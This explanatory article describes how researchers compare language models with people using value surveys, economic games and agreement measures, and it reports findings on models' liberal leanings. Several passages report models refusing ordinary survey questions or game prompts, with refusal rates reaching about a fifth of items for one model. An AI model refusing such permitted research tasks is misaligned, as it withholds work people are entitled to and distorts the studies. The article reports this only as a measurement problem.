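# Comparing Language Models with People Using Value Surveys and Behavioural Games

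## Value surveys, economic games and how a language model answers them

Researchers compare language models with people by giving both the same value surveys and behavioural games. Value surveys are standard questionnaires that social scientists use to measure what people think is important or right. Behavioural games are laboratory experiments in which participants divide or pool money. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can take part in either because it can take instructions and reply in ordinary language. Some researchers want to know what leanings a model shows when people ask it for advice. Others hope that models can stand in for human respondents, who cost more and take longer.

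In 2023 and 2024, interviewers for the European Social Survey asked people in 30 countries whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful. Respondents answered with a whole number from 0 (careful) to 10 (trusting). Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put the same question to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They kept the survey's wording and added a sentence that told the model to reply with a whole number and explained the two ends of the scale. They asked each model 20 times and used its most frequent answer. If a model's answer was 7 and a respondent in Sofia said 3, the two were four points apart on the eleven-point scale. The agreement score for that person and that model is the average of such gaps over all the questions, reversed so that closer answers score higher.

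The World Values Survey has nearly the same question but allows only two answers. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue page of the International Household Survey Network, reports that 39.6% of 2,596 American respondents chose trust in 2017 and 60.1% chose care. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) gives 64.9% for trust in China in 2018. The human result is a response distribution, the share of respondents who gave each answer. A single reply from a model can't be compared with a percentage, so researchers have to run the model many times and count the answers, or get a distribution from it some other way.

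### The questionnaires

The World Values Survey has the wider reach. It has had more than 450,000 respondents in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, by the Policy Institute at King's. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and the World Values Survey (2025) planned the eighth for 2024 to 2026, in over 80 countries. The questions cover subjects such as religion, the family, corruption, migration and confidence in the courts. In one typical item, the interviewer shows a card with eleven qualities that children might learn at home, beginning with good manners and ending with obedience, and the respondent chooses up to five as especially important.

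The master questionnaire for the seventh wave of the World Values Survey requires interviewers to read every question exactly as written and in the same order, and to explain that no answer is right or wrong. They may not read out "don't know" as an option, but they record it if the respondent volunteers it. Even when a model gets the same wording, the interview is not quite the same, because the model usually gets only the question and a demand for a number. The language can also differ. Wightman and colleagues prompted only in English, whereas the human answers came from interviews in many languages.

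The European Social Survey began in 2002 and covers people aged 15 and over in private households. Its eleventh wave, the one in the trust example, has 50,116 respondents. Another of its items asks how far the respondent feels a personal responsibility to try to reduce climate change, again from 0 to 10. The survey measures differences between countries very reliably. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), which uses 42 of its items, reports that estimates of these differences from two random halves of the human sample have a median correlation of 0.98. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because the World Values Survey is so old and so widely published that its questions and results are very probably in models' training data.

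Most of these questions concern attitudes, meaning views about particular things such as a parliament or a policy. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) argues that attitudes are a poor way to measure values. He points out that different values can lead to the same opinion. Someone who names free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe that fears the government. Answers about specific matters also change with circumstances. He cites an experiment on a four-item scale that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists", in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many respondents were classified as each.

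Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance, and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. It distinguishes ten values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Seeking success for yourself, for instance, tends to get in the way of looking after others. Two pairs of opposites summarize the circle: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence.

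| Part of the circle | Values, with the goal of each |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty, excitement, challenge) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms); tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
| Self-enhancement | Power (status, control over people and resources); achievement (success by social standards) |
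| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to you); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure) |

Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. People differ a good deal in which values they put first, but which values conflict with each other stays much the same. Researchers testing a model can therefore check which values it rates highest, and whether sets of answers that rate power highly also rate universalism lower, as people's answers tend to. Researchers normally subtract each respondent's average rating before comparing, because only relative importance matters and a respondent who marks everything as important has revealed no priorities.

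Schwartz devised the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the ten values. The interviewer describes a series of people, and the respondent rates each on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait, used to measure power, describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits; longer ones have 40 and 57. The 21-portrait version takes most people two to five minutes, but it is imprecise. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) lists its average reliability as 0.57, against 0.77 for the 57-item version. Reliability here means how consistently people answer the items for one value, with 1 being perfect.

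The portraits are meant for people who have never put their values into abstract words but can still recognise a value when they compare themselves with someone who holds it. This reasoning applies poorly to a language model, because it is unclear what the model compares the portrait with. A reply of "very much like me" may reflect little more than which traits its makers, or its training text, treat as admirable.

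### The games

A generous answer to a survey costs nothing, but economists have designed games in which generosity costs participants money, because they are paid according to their choices. Five of these games recur in work on language models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gathers the usual human results for these five games, mostly from meta-analyses that pool dozens of experiments. It uses the results as human anchors, which are published results definite enough to test a model against.

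In the dictator game, one player receives a sum, such as 100 points, and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Someone who cares only about their own payoff would give nothing, but people give about 28 points on average.

In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers the responder a share of the 100 points. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A purely self-interested responder would take any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. Human proposers offer about 40 points, and responders turn down about 16% of offers. Some responders give up 20 points to stop the proposer from getting 80.

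In the trust game, the first player may send any part of an endowment to the second. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the second player may send some of it back. Purely self-interested players would again send nothing, because the second player has no reason to return anything and so the first has no reason to send. On average, people send about half of the endowment and return about 37% of what they could. With an endowment of 10 points, the first player sends 5, which become 15, and gets back about 5.5. The first player therefore finishes with roughly 10.5 points, only slightly more than by sending nothing.

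The public goods game moves from pairs to groups. In Bin Tareaf's version, four players get 20 points each in every round and decide privately how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each of the four players, whoever put it there. If player *i* contributes *c*ᵢ, the payoff for the round is

20 − *c*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄).

Each contributed point thus returns 0.4 to its owner and 1.6 to the group as a whole, so the owner loses 0.6 by contributing it while the group gains 0.6. If all four players keep everything, each ends the round with 20. If all four contribute everything, the pool holds 80 and each gets 32. If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the contributors get 24 each and the free rider gets 44. A player always ends up with more by keeping their points, whatever the others do, but if all four do so, each gets less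 than if they had all contributed.

Human groups contribute near half the endowment in the first round, and less as the rounds go by. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, so when some members of a group hold back, the rest gradually do too.

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the same conflict to two players and two actions. These are the usual payoffs in points per round, with your own first and the other player's second:

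| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. It is therefore always the better move in a single round, yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. When the same pair plays ten rounds, a player who defects early may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. The human results used for comparison are the range of average cooperation rates across studies, the decline in cooperation over the rounds, and the jump in defection in the last round.

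An average alone is a weak basis for comparison, though. A mean gift of 28 points could come from a population in which everybody gives 28, or from one in which 56% give half and the rest give nothing. A model that always gave 28 would match both means but behave like only the first population. Bin Tareaf therefore stresses that the central findings of the human literature are distributions and trajectories, and for public goods he tests both starting and final contributions.

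### Getting an answer out of a model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The draw depends first on the prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt may include a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Wightman and colleagues left the system prompt empty and gave no hint of who was supposed to be answering. Replies under these conditions are the model's default answers.

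A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's answers. The model computes a score *z* for each candidate token, and at temperature *T* the chance of drawing that token is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). If a model would answer "6" with probability 0.6 and "7" with probability 0.4 at temperature 1, those probabilities become about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the model almost always answers "6". In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve published experiments and found that three set the temperature to 0 and five set it to 1. Using the default does not standardise the temperature either, since the defaults of the four models they tested ranged from 0.3 to 1.

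Because of this randomness, researchers repeat each question, 20 times in the trust example and 100 times for each condition in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The spread of answers across runs depends partly on a setting that the experimenter can change, so it can't be interpreted as if each run were a different person in a population. Models also differ greatly in how much their answers vary. Over 20 runs at default settings, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77% of the questions that Wightman and colleagues asked, and DeepSeek V4 did so for only 15%. Using only the most frequent answer to each question hides this difference.

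*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to read a model's answer. Researchers can look up the probabilities that the model assigns to the option labels, such as A, B and C, before it writes anything, or they can let it write and extract the choice from the text. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) instead uses a prompt that gives the model five survey questions, with the percentage of people who chose each option, and has the model estimate the percentages for a new question. This produces a whole distribution at once, but it measures something closer to the model's estimate of public opinion than to any opinion of its own.

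A language model's default answers come from two stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text by many authors, which leaves it able to continue text in almost any voice. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, partly by training it on examples of good replies. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge which of several replies is better. Developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. The raters' tastes and the developer's instructions to them can therefore influence what the finished model says about trust or tradition. A survey of finished models cannot separate this influence from that of the original text. Doing so would require questioning the same model before and after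 post-training.

Post-training also teaches models to decline. Asked to play an economic game, a model may reply that as an AI it cannot make decisions or accept payment. Only four of the twelve experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how many invalid answers they had discarded. In the European comparison, refusal rates ran from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these dealt with controversial topics or particular institutions. Two of the eight, on the respondent's place between left and right and on whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment, were also the questions that people most often skipped. The agreement scores are therefore based on a slightly less controversial questionnaire than the one people filled in, and they leave out questions on which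 a model's leanings would be of particular interest.

The games are also harder to interpret for a model, which has no money to lose. A person who gives away 28 points in the dictator game gives up real money. In four of the twelve experiments, the prompt described an imaginary payment scheme to the model. Six did not mention one, and two did so only for some tasks, but the model could not spend anything in any of them. Its choice shows what it writes when a prompt describes a conflict between its own payoff and someone else's. This is useful to know about a system that may one day negotiate or allocate money for a user, but the choice lacks the financial sacrifice that made the game informative about people.

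### Describing a model and predicting people

Researchers compare models with people for two purposes, which call for different prompts. To learn a model's own tendencies, they collect its default answers, none of which is right or wrong, and find out which people give similar ones. In the European study, the ten models had average agreement scores between 0.58 and 0.75 on the questions that all of them answered. These scores measure how close each model's stated views are to those of the respondents as a whole.

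Silicon sampling uses a language model to predict people's answers, and the prompt specifies whom the model should answer for. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) uses the World Values Survey in Singapore. Its persona prompt sets the year as 2020, includes a visit from a researcher, and describes the respondent with 14 variables, including age, marital status, schooling, job, religion and the language spoken at home. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* also builds its backstories from the demographic details of real respondents, in this case to the European Social Survey. In silicon sampling, the correct answer is the one the real person gave, so any different answer from the model is an error.

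A model's default answers are little evidence of how well it can predict other people's answers. A model that gives thoroughly egalitarian answers by default may still predict a traditionalist's replies very well, and one whose defaults are close to the national average may fail to predict how a farmer's answers differ from a lawyer's.

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the 57-item portrait questionnaire to an earlier generation of models, comprising GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four smaller open models, 300 times for each kind of prompt. With the plain instructions, the 300 sets of answers did not resemble those of 300 people. When each prompt also told the model to answer as a person who cared about something in particular, such as protecting nature or obeying the rules, both the ranking of the values and the pattern of conflicts between them came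 close to the human data.

More recent work sometimes mixes the two kinds of answer. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) builds an artificial population by prompting models to prize one or another of Schwartz's ten values. Psychological research cited in the paper finds that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, and one version of the population uses the model's default answers to represent them. That version matched the human value structure best on average. The match is evidence that the default model can stand in for an unremarkable person when predicting human values, but it leaves open whether a model that advises millions of people should have that person's values.

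## How agreement between a model and people is calculated

Suppose a survey item has five possible answers, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and 30% of people answer 1, 10% answer 2, 20% answer 3, 10% answer 4 and 30% answer 5. Researchers put the same item to two models many times. Model A answers 3 every time. Model B answers 1 in 10% of its runs, 2 in 25%, 3 in 30%, 4 in 25% and 5 in 10%. Model B is closer to the human response distribution because most of its answers, like most people's, are something other than 3, but two common ways of calculating agreement give both models the same result.

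### Averages and single respondents

The crudest measure is the distance between averages. Let *p*ₖ be the share of people who give answer *k*, and *m*ₖ the share of the model's runs that give it. The distance is

|Σ *k* × *m*ₖ − Σ *k* × *p*ₖ|.

The human average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 3. Both models also average 3, so the distance is zero for both, even though A always answers 3 and only 20% of people chose that answer.

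In the European Social Survey study, Wightman and colleagues compare the model with one respondent at a time. For a question with *R* answer options, the score is

1 − |*a*ₚ − *a*ₘ| / *R*,

where *a*ₚ is the person's answer and *a*ₘ the model's most frequent one. A model's overall score is the average over all questions and people. In the example, the most frequent answer of both models is 3. Of the people, 60% are two steps away from 3, 20% are one step away and 20% agree with it. The average gap is therefore 1.4, and both models score 1 − 1.4/5 = 0.72.

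That score is close to the lowest any model could get on this item. A model that always answered 2, or always answered 4, would score 0.68, and one that always chose the same extreme would score 0.60. Part of the reason is that the divisor keeps every score above zero. Two people at opposite ends of a five-point scale are four steps apart and still score 0.2 with each other. On an eleven-point scale the lowest possible score is 0.09. The formula also treats every step as equally large, so the difference between "agree" and "agree strongly" counts as much as the difference between "agree" and "neither".

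### Whole distributions

To separate A from B, a measure has to use all of the answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from American opinion polls by Pew Research. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all of the answers by one step costs 1 and moving a tenth of them costs 0.1. For ordered answers it is easy to calculate. Let *P*ₖ be the share of people who answer *k* or lower, and *M*ₖ the same share for the model. Then

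*W* = Σ |*P*ₖ − *M*ₖ|, summed over *k* from 1 to *R* − 1.

Over the first four answers, the running totals of the human shares are 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, and those for B are 0.10, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.90. The absolute differences are 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, which add up to *W* = 0.5. For A, the totals are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and *W* = 1.4. Dividing *W* by *R* − 1, the greatest possible distance, gives normalised distances of 0.125 for B and 0.35 for A. OpinionQA's agreement score is 1 minus the normalised distance, averaged over questions. On this question alone, B would score 0.875 and A 0.65.

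A's distance and its average gap in the per-person calculation are both 1.4. The agreement score is 0.65 here and 0.72 in the per-person calculation only because this formula divides by 4 and the other divides by 5. That difference is reason enough not to compare agreement scores across studies.

Santurkar and colleagues rejected measures that ignore the order of the answers, such as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and people's shares for each answer. If everybody answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" and one that always answered "not at all" would be equally wrong by total variation. The first model would be much closer to people by the Wasserstein distance.

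The choice of measure matters even among measures that ignore the order of the answers. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models with human experts on a security survey. Agreement looks high under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions is from their midpoint, but is much lower for most models under 1/(1 + χ²), a score based on the chi-square statistic. Model B shows a similar gap. One minus its Jensen–Shannon divergence from people is 0.87, but its chi-square score, calculated from the same shares, is 0.57. The chi-square score is lower because chi-square divides each squared error by the human share, which gives heavy weight to B's surplus of 2s and 4s, answers that few people choose.

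### Patterns across questions

A model can match people on each question separately and still combine answers in ways that people don't. Suppose two survey items split people in the same proportions, and everyone who strongly agrees with the first strongly disagrees with the second. A model could reproduce both distributions exactly, with a Wasserstein distance of zero on each, even if its answers to the two items were unrelated.

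Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, test for this by comparing correlation matrices. They take 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups of respondents, such as women, conservatives and Germans. For each group they calculate the average answer to each question, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then they calculate the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups. They repeat this with a model's answers on behalf of the same groups, which gives two lists of 18,528 correlations, one for people and one for the model.

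They compare the lists in two ways. The Pearson correlation between them shows whether the same pairs of questions go together. The root mean square error,

√( Σ (*u*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)² / *n* ),

where *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the human and the model's correlation for pair *i* and *n* is the number of pairs, shows whether the links are equally strong. If three human correlations were 0.6, −0.4 and 0.2 and the model's were 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the Pearson correlation would be a perfect 1, but the error would be 0.22, because the model's links are only half as strong.

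The two kinds of test can rank methods differently. OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group, matched people's answers to individual questions more closely. Persona prompts given to Phi-3, a small model from 2024, came slightly closer on the correlations between questions, but neither method reproduced the human pattern. Each correlation was calculated from only ten groups, so the matrices describe how groups differ and could miss how one person's opinions are related.

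Yehudai and colleagues also use correlation matrices, for Schwartz's ten values, and calculate two scores. The first is the Pearson correlation between the human and the model's tables of links between values and behaviours. For the second, they turn the correlations among the ten values into a flat map, on which values that go together lie close to each other. They shift, rotate and resize the model's map to fit the human map as closely as possible, then subtract the remaining misfit from 1. This second score ranged from about 0.71 to 0.88. Zero is not the right baseline for it, because the fitting step would find some resemblance even between two unrelated maps.

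### Comparing people with people

The per-person score has the same problem, and the five-point item shows how serious it can be. The answers of two people drawn at random differ by 1.8 points on average, so two people score 1 − 1.8/5 = 0.64 with each other. Model A, whose answer is neutral, scores 0.72, which means it agrees with people more than they agree with each other.

This happens because the middle answer is never far from anyone's answer. The fixed answer that minimises the average gap is always the median, which is 3 here. A model that varies as people do must sometimes give an answer far from that of the person it is compared with. The next table adds a third model, which copies the human distribution exactly.

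| Measure | Model A | Model B | Exact copy of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between averages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-person score, most frequent answer | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Per-person score, averaged over all runs | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Normalised Wasserstein distance | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Variance as a share of human variance | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The perfect copy ranks last on the per-person score because its most frequent answer is 1 or 5, and either answer differs from what a large part of the population chose.

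Wightman and colleagues calculated how an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint would score with different groups, and concluded that the tendency of some groups to give more extreme answers doesn't explain their main results. But answering near the middle could still raise a model's score. Mistral Large, which they found tends to answer this way, has the second-highest average score of their ten models, so that score is weak evidence that its views are typical of Europeans.

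An agreement score therefore needs a human-to-human baseline of the same kind. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used a different kind of baseline. Its models graded the output of a drug-discovery system, and they agreed with the majority vote of human graders more than pairs of human graders agreed with each other. The paper warns against reading much into this, because a majority vote has already averaged out the quirks of individual graders.

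For distributions, the natural baseline is the distance between two samples of people. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared eight fairly small open-weight models, most of them from 2024, with 843 Americans in a survey experiment on affordable housing. They repeatedly drew two samples from the human answers and measured the Wasserstein distance between them, which averaged 0.147 steps on a four-point scale. The distance between people and Qwen 2.5 14B, their most successful model in other respects, was 0.721 steps. It exceeded the human baseline in all 18 combinations of party, housing tenure and proximity to the project.

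Without such a baseline, a small sample can make a good model look bad. If researchers ran the exact copy in the table only 20 times, its normalised distance from people would be about 0.08 by chance alone, not far below B's 0.125. With 500 runs, it would be under 0.02.

For OpinionQA's baseline, Santurkar and colleagues scored 60 whole demographic groups against the American population, and each group was closer to it than any of the nine models then tested.

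### What repeated runs stand for

Twenty runs of Model B yield, on average, two 1s, five 2s, six 3s, five 4s and two 5s. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that counting these runs as twenty respondents inflates the sample size and makes the results look more certain than they are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication, a term from biology. A researcher who runs ten models 20 times each and averages each model's runs has ten observations for comparing models, not 200. More runs of Model B make the estimate of its response distribution more precise, but only for the prompt and settings used, and they provide no evidence about other models.

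Majority voting keeps only the most common of the twenty answers. For Model B, it discards fourteen answers, and the winning answer has only a small lead. In another batch, 2 or 4 could easily come out ahead, and the score would drop from 0.72 to 0.68. Wightman and colleagues checked how much this matters by resampling each model's 20 answers. The winning answer changed at least once on 4 of 45 questions for Claude Opus 4.6 and on 23 for DeepSeek V4. When they resampled only the respondents, DeepSeek V4's score had a 95% interval from 0.608 to 0.609. When they also resampled the model's answers, which could change the set of usable questions, the interval ran from 0.594 to 0.650. They conclude that the absolute score isn't very meaningful. The differences between groups of people, which were their main interest, stayed stable.

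Comparing only the most common answers can also overstate how closely a model agrees with people. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. This method would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats, whose actual opinions are much more varied.

### Refusals

A refusal has no place on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", so Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compare the refusal rates of models and people separately. This is reasonable if refusals are rare, as they were in OpinionQA. But if a model declines in 15 of 20 runs and answers 4 in the other five, rescaling makes it indistinguishable from a model that answers 4 every time.

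Dropping whole questions causes a different bias, because one model's refusals can change another model's score. In the European study, GPT-5.5 scored 0.607 on the 52 of 53 items it answered at least once, but 0.581 on the 45 items that all ten models answered. Claude Opus 4.7's score barely changed, from 0.746 to 0.745. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 0.139 to 0.164, mainly because the comparison dropped questions that GPT-5.5 had answered. Scoring all models on the same questions is still fairer than scoring each on whichever questions it answered, but publishing both figures, as Wightman and colleagues do, lets readers judge the effect.

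Missing answers can change which people a study's results describe. Cai and colleagues gave Mistral 7B persona prompts for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and used four versions of the questions that came before the housing items. Only 171 of 720 sessions produced a complete set of answers. Of the 180 matched sets, 29 were complete in all four versions, and all 29 had a Democratic persona. The researchers treated the comparison as impossible. If they had deleted the incomplete sessions, they would have reported a result about simulated Democrats as if it covered all three groups. In a related experiment, where one condition produced no valid answers, they calculated the lowest and highest effects that the missing answers could have produced. The range included negative, zero and positive effects.

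### Equivalence tests

Each of these measures produces a number, and researchers must still decide whether it is close enough to count as agreement. They often run an ordinary significance test and, if it finds no significant difference, report that the model and people agree. This is a mistake, because the sample may only have been too small to detect a difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) documents the same mistake throughout psychology.

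An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still be too small to matter, and then tries to rule out anything larger. In the standard version, called two one-sided tests, *d* is the observed difference, *SE* its standard error and ±Δ the margin. The researcher calculates

*t*₁ = (*d* + Δ) / *SE* and *t*₂ = (*d* − Δ) / *SE*,

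and declares equivalence only if *t*₁ is significantly above zero and *t*₂ significantly below it. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −Δ and +Δ.

Model A's average equals the human average, so *d* = 0. In this example, the equivalence margin is 0.2 scale points. If the human data come from 100 people, the 90% interval runs from about −0.27 to +0.27. An ordinary test finds no difference, but the equivalence test fails because a difference of 0.25, which is larger than the margin, remains quite possible. With 1,000 people, the interval shrinks to ±0.08, and Model A passes the equivalence test for its average even though it still gives the same answer every time.

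The choice of margin can determine whether a model counts as matching people, so researchers should fix it before they see the data. For the games, Bin Tareaf set margins of 0.05 for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, 0.07 for the trust game and 0.10 for public goods contributions, all as shares of the amount at stake. He deposited them publicly about three hours before the first run. To match the human anchor of 0.40 in the ultimatum game, the interval for a model's average offer has to lie between 0.35 and 0.45. The test treats the anchor as a fixed number, although it is an estimate from a pool of experiments.

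The choice of margin can determine whether a model passes. Cai and colleagues measured how much support for a housing project drops when the project is an eighth of a mile from the respondent's home instead of two miles, and compared the drop among owners with the drop among renters. The difference between owners and renters was −0.285 points for people and −0.242 for Qwen 2.5 14B, and the 90% interval for the gap between those two figures was −0.058 to +0.139. With the planned margin of 0.20, Qwen was the only one of eight models to pass. None would have passed at 0.10, and both Qwen and Phi-4 would have passed at 0.25.

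There is no agreed way to choose the margin. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, a 2025 paper on replacing human annotators with models, bases it on the usual variation between people, so a model may differ from them about as much as they differ from one another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin each result would have passed. It presents these figures only as limits on how large an effect could be, since anyone who chooses a margin after seeing the results can always find one wide enough.

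Passing the test is evidence of agreement only on the quantity tested. Qwen's overall figure for the difference between owners and renters was close to the human one partly because two errors cancelled out. The model understated the difference among Republicans (−0.044, compared with −0.335 for people) and overstated it among independents (−0.500, compared with −0.326 for people).

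## What models answer on value and opinion surveys

When researchers ask language models for their own views, most models give socially liberal answers, closest on average to those of people in northern Europe and English-speaking countries. Studies since 2023 have found this lean in models from many developers, but their results differ on how closely the answers match those of any real population. Researchers have not yet established why models lean this way.

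### Early studies, 2023 and 2024

According to the summary in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), the models' answers in the OpinionQA study were least like those of widowed people, people aged 65 or over and people who often attend religious services. The newest models at the time, which were trained on human ratings, matched the American public's opinions least well. This was an early sign that post-training can move a model's answers further from average opinion.

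In the same year, Durmus and colleagues extended the method beyond the United States with GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with the distribution of answers in each country. *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) reports that the models Durmus and colleagues tested underrepresented opinion outside the West.

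Other researchers placed models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which political scientists use to compare countries. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten survey measures behind the map: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, national pride, the acceptability of homosexuality and of abortion, post-materialism and an index of autonomy. Factor analysis, which summarises many correlated answers with a few dimensions, reduces these measures to two scores for each respondent. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the second from survival values, which centre on economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and autonomy. A country's position on the map is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

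In 2024, Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 112 countries on ten World Values Survey questions. All five models' answers were close to those of the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. However, ten questions is a small number, and some of them are poorly suited to models. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that some of the survey's questions ask more about respondents' experience than about their values. For example, a model has never signed a petition, so its answer to a question about signing one can't be a report of anything it did.

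### Claude and ninety countries

Pourdavood's own experiment uses more questions and a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, answered 55 items from the World Values Survey five times each, with system prompt instructions to choose the option that best represented its view and not to explain. Pourdavood compared the answers with national averages from 90 countries. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those of Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28). The United States ranked 14th, at 0.77.

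Pourdavood also calculated Claude's position on the cultural map from the items that fit its two dimensions. Claude scored 0.44 on the first dimension, close to Germany. On the second, self-expression, it scored 1.881, which is higher than any country but only negligibly above Denmark's 1.869.

According to the study, Claude holds positions that no human population holds. On 31 of the 47 items with enough usable answers, Claude's answer lay outside the range of all 90 countries. When asked to rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10, Claude answered 10 every time, while the national averages ranged from 1.12 to 9.02. It always answered 1 for the death penalty, for which the lowest national average was 1.67.

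These comparisons measure a single respondent against national averages. A national average can reach 10 only if everybody in the country answers 10, so any person who answers 10 is also "beyond" every country. The problem is worst for items with only two answers. For the item on whether respondents would object to drug addicts as neighbours, coded 1 if they would and 2 if they would not, national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64. Claude answered 2 every time, which put it outside that range even though 64% of respondents in the most tolerant country gave the same answer. A model that always answered 1 would also have fallen outside the range.

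A few items are harder to explain away. On income equality, Claude answered 2 on a ten-point scale, which is not an endpoint, and the lowest national average was 4.37. The combination of answers is also unusual. Claude chose the most tolerant option on all eight questions about neighbours and disagreed as strongly as possible with every statement that men make better leaders or have a stronger claim to jobs and income. Some people would give the same answers, but national averages can't show how many, so we would need to count the individual respondents who share the whole pattern.

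Pourdavood picked the questions on which countries differ most, because a question that everyone answers alike can't be used to compare cultural leanings. The figure of 31 out of 47 therefore covers Claude's answers on divisive subjects, and the proportion would probably be lower for the survey as a whole.

### A comparison of 106 models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared many more models with people, both as individuals and by country. The human data come from about 95,000 respondents in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Of the 106 models, 23 are closed, meaning that they are available only through the developer's service, and 83 are open for anyone to download. Each model answered 242 survey items against 625 backgrounds, which varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. Because the prompts described these circumstances,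 the results are not quite default answers.

The researchers converted all answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values, giving each person and model a profile of ten numbers. They then measured how far each model's average profile was from the average of all respondents. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Distance from the human average | Highest-scoring values |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence |
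| GPT-5 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |
| Kimi K2 | 0.945 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | Stimulation, achievement, conformity |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | Universalism, stimulation, self-direction |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | Hedonism, power, benevolence |

If GPT-5's distance were spread evenly over the ten values, it would be about 0.31 on each, on scales that run from 0 to 1 for people. Telling models to reason step by step before answering made much less difference, moving no value by more than 0.056 on average.

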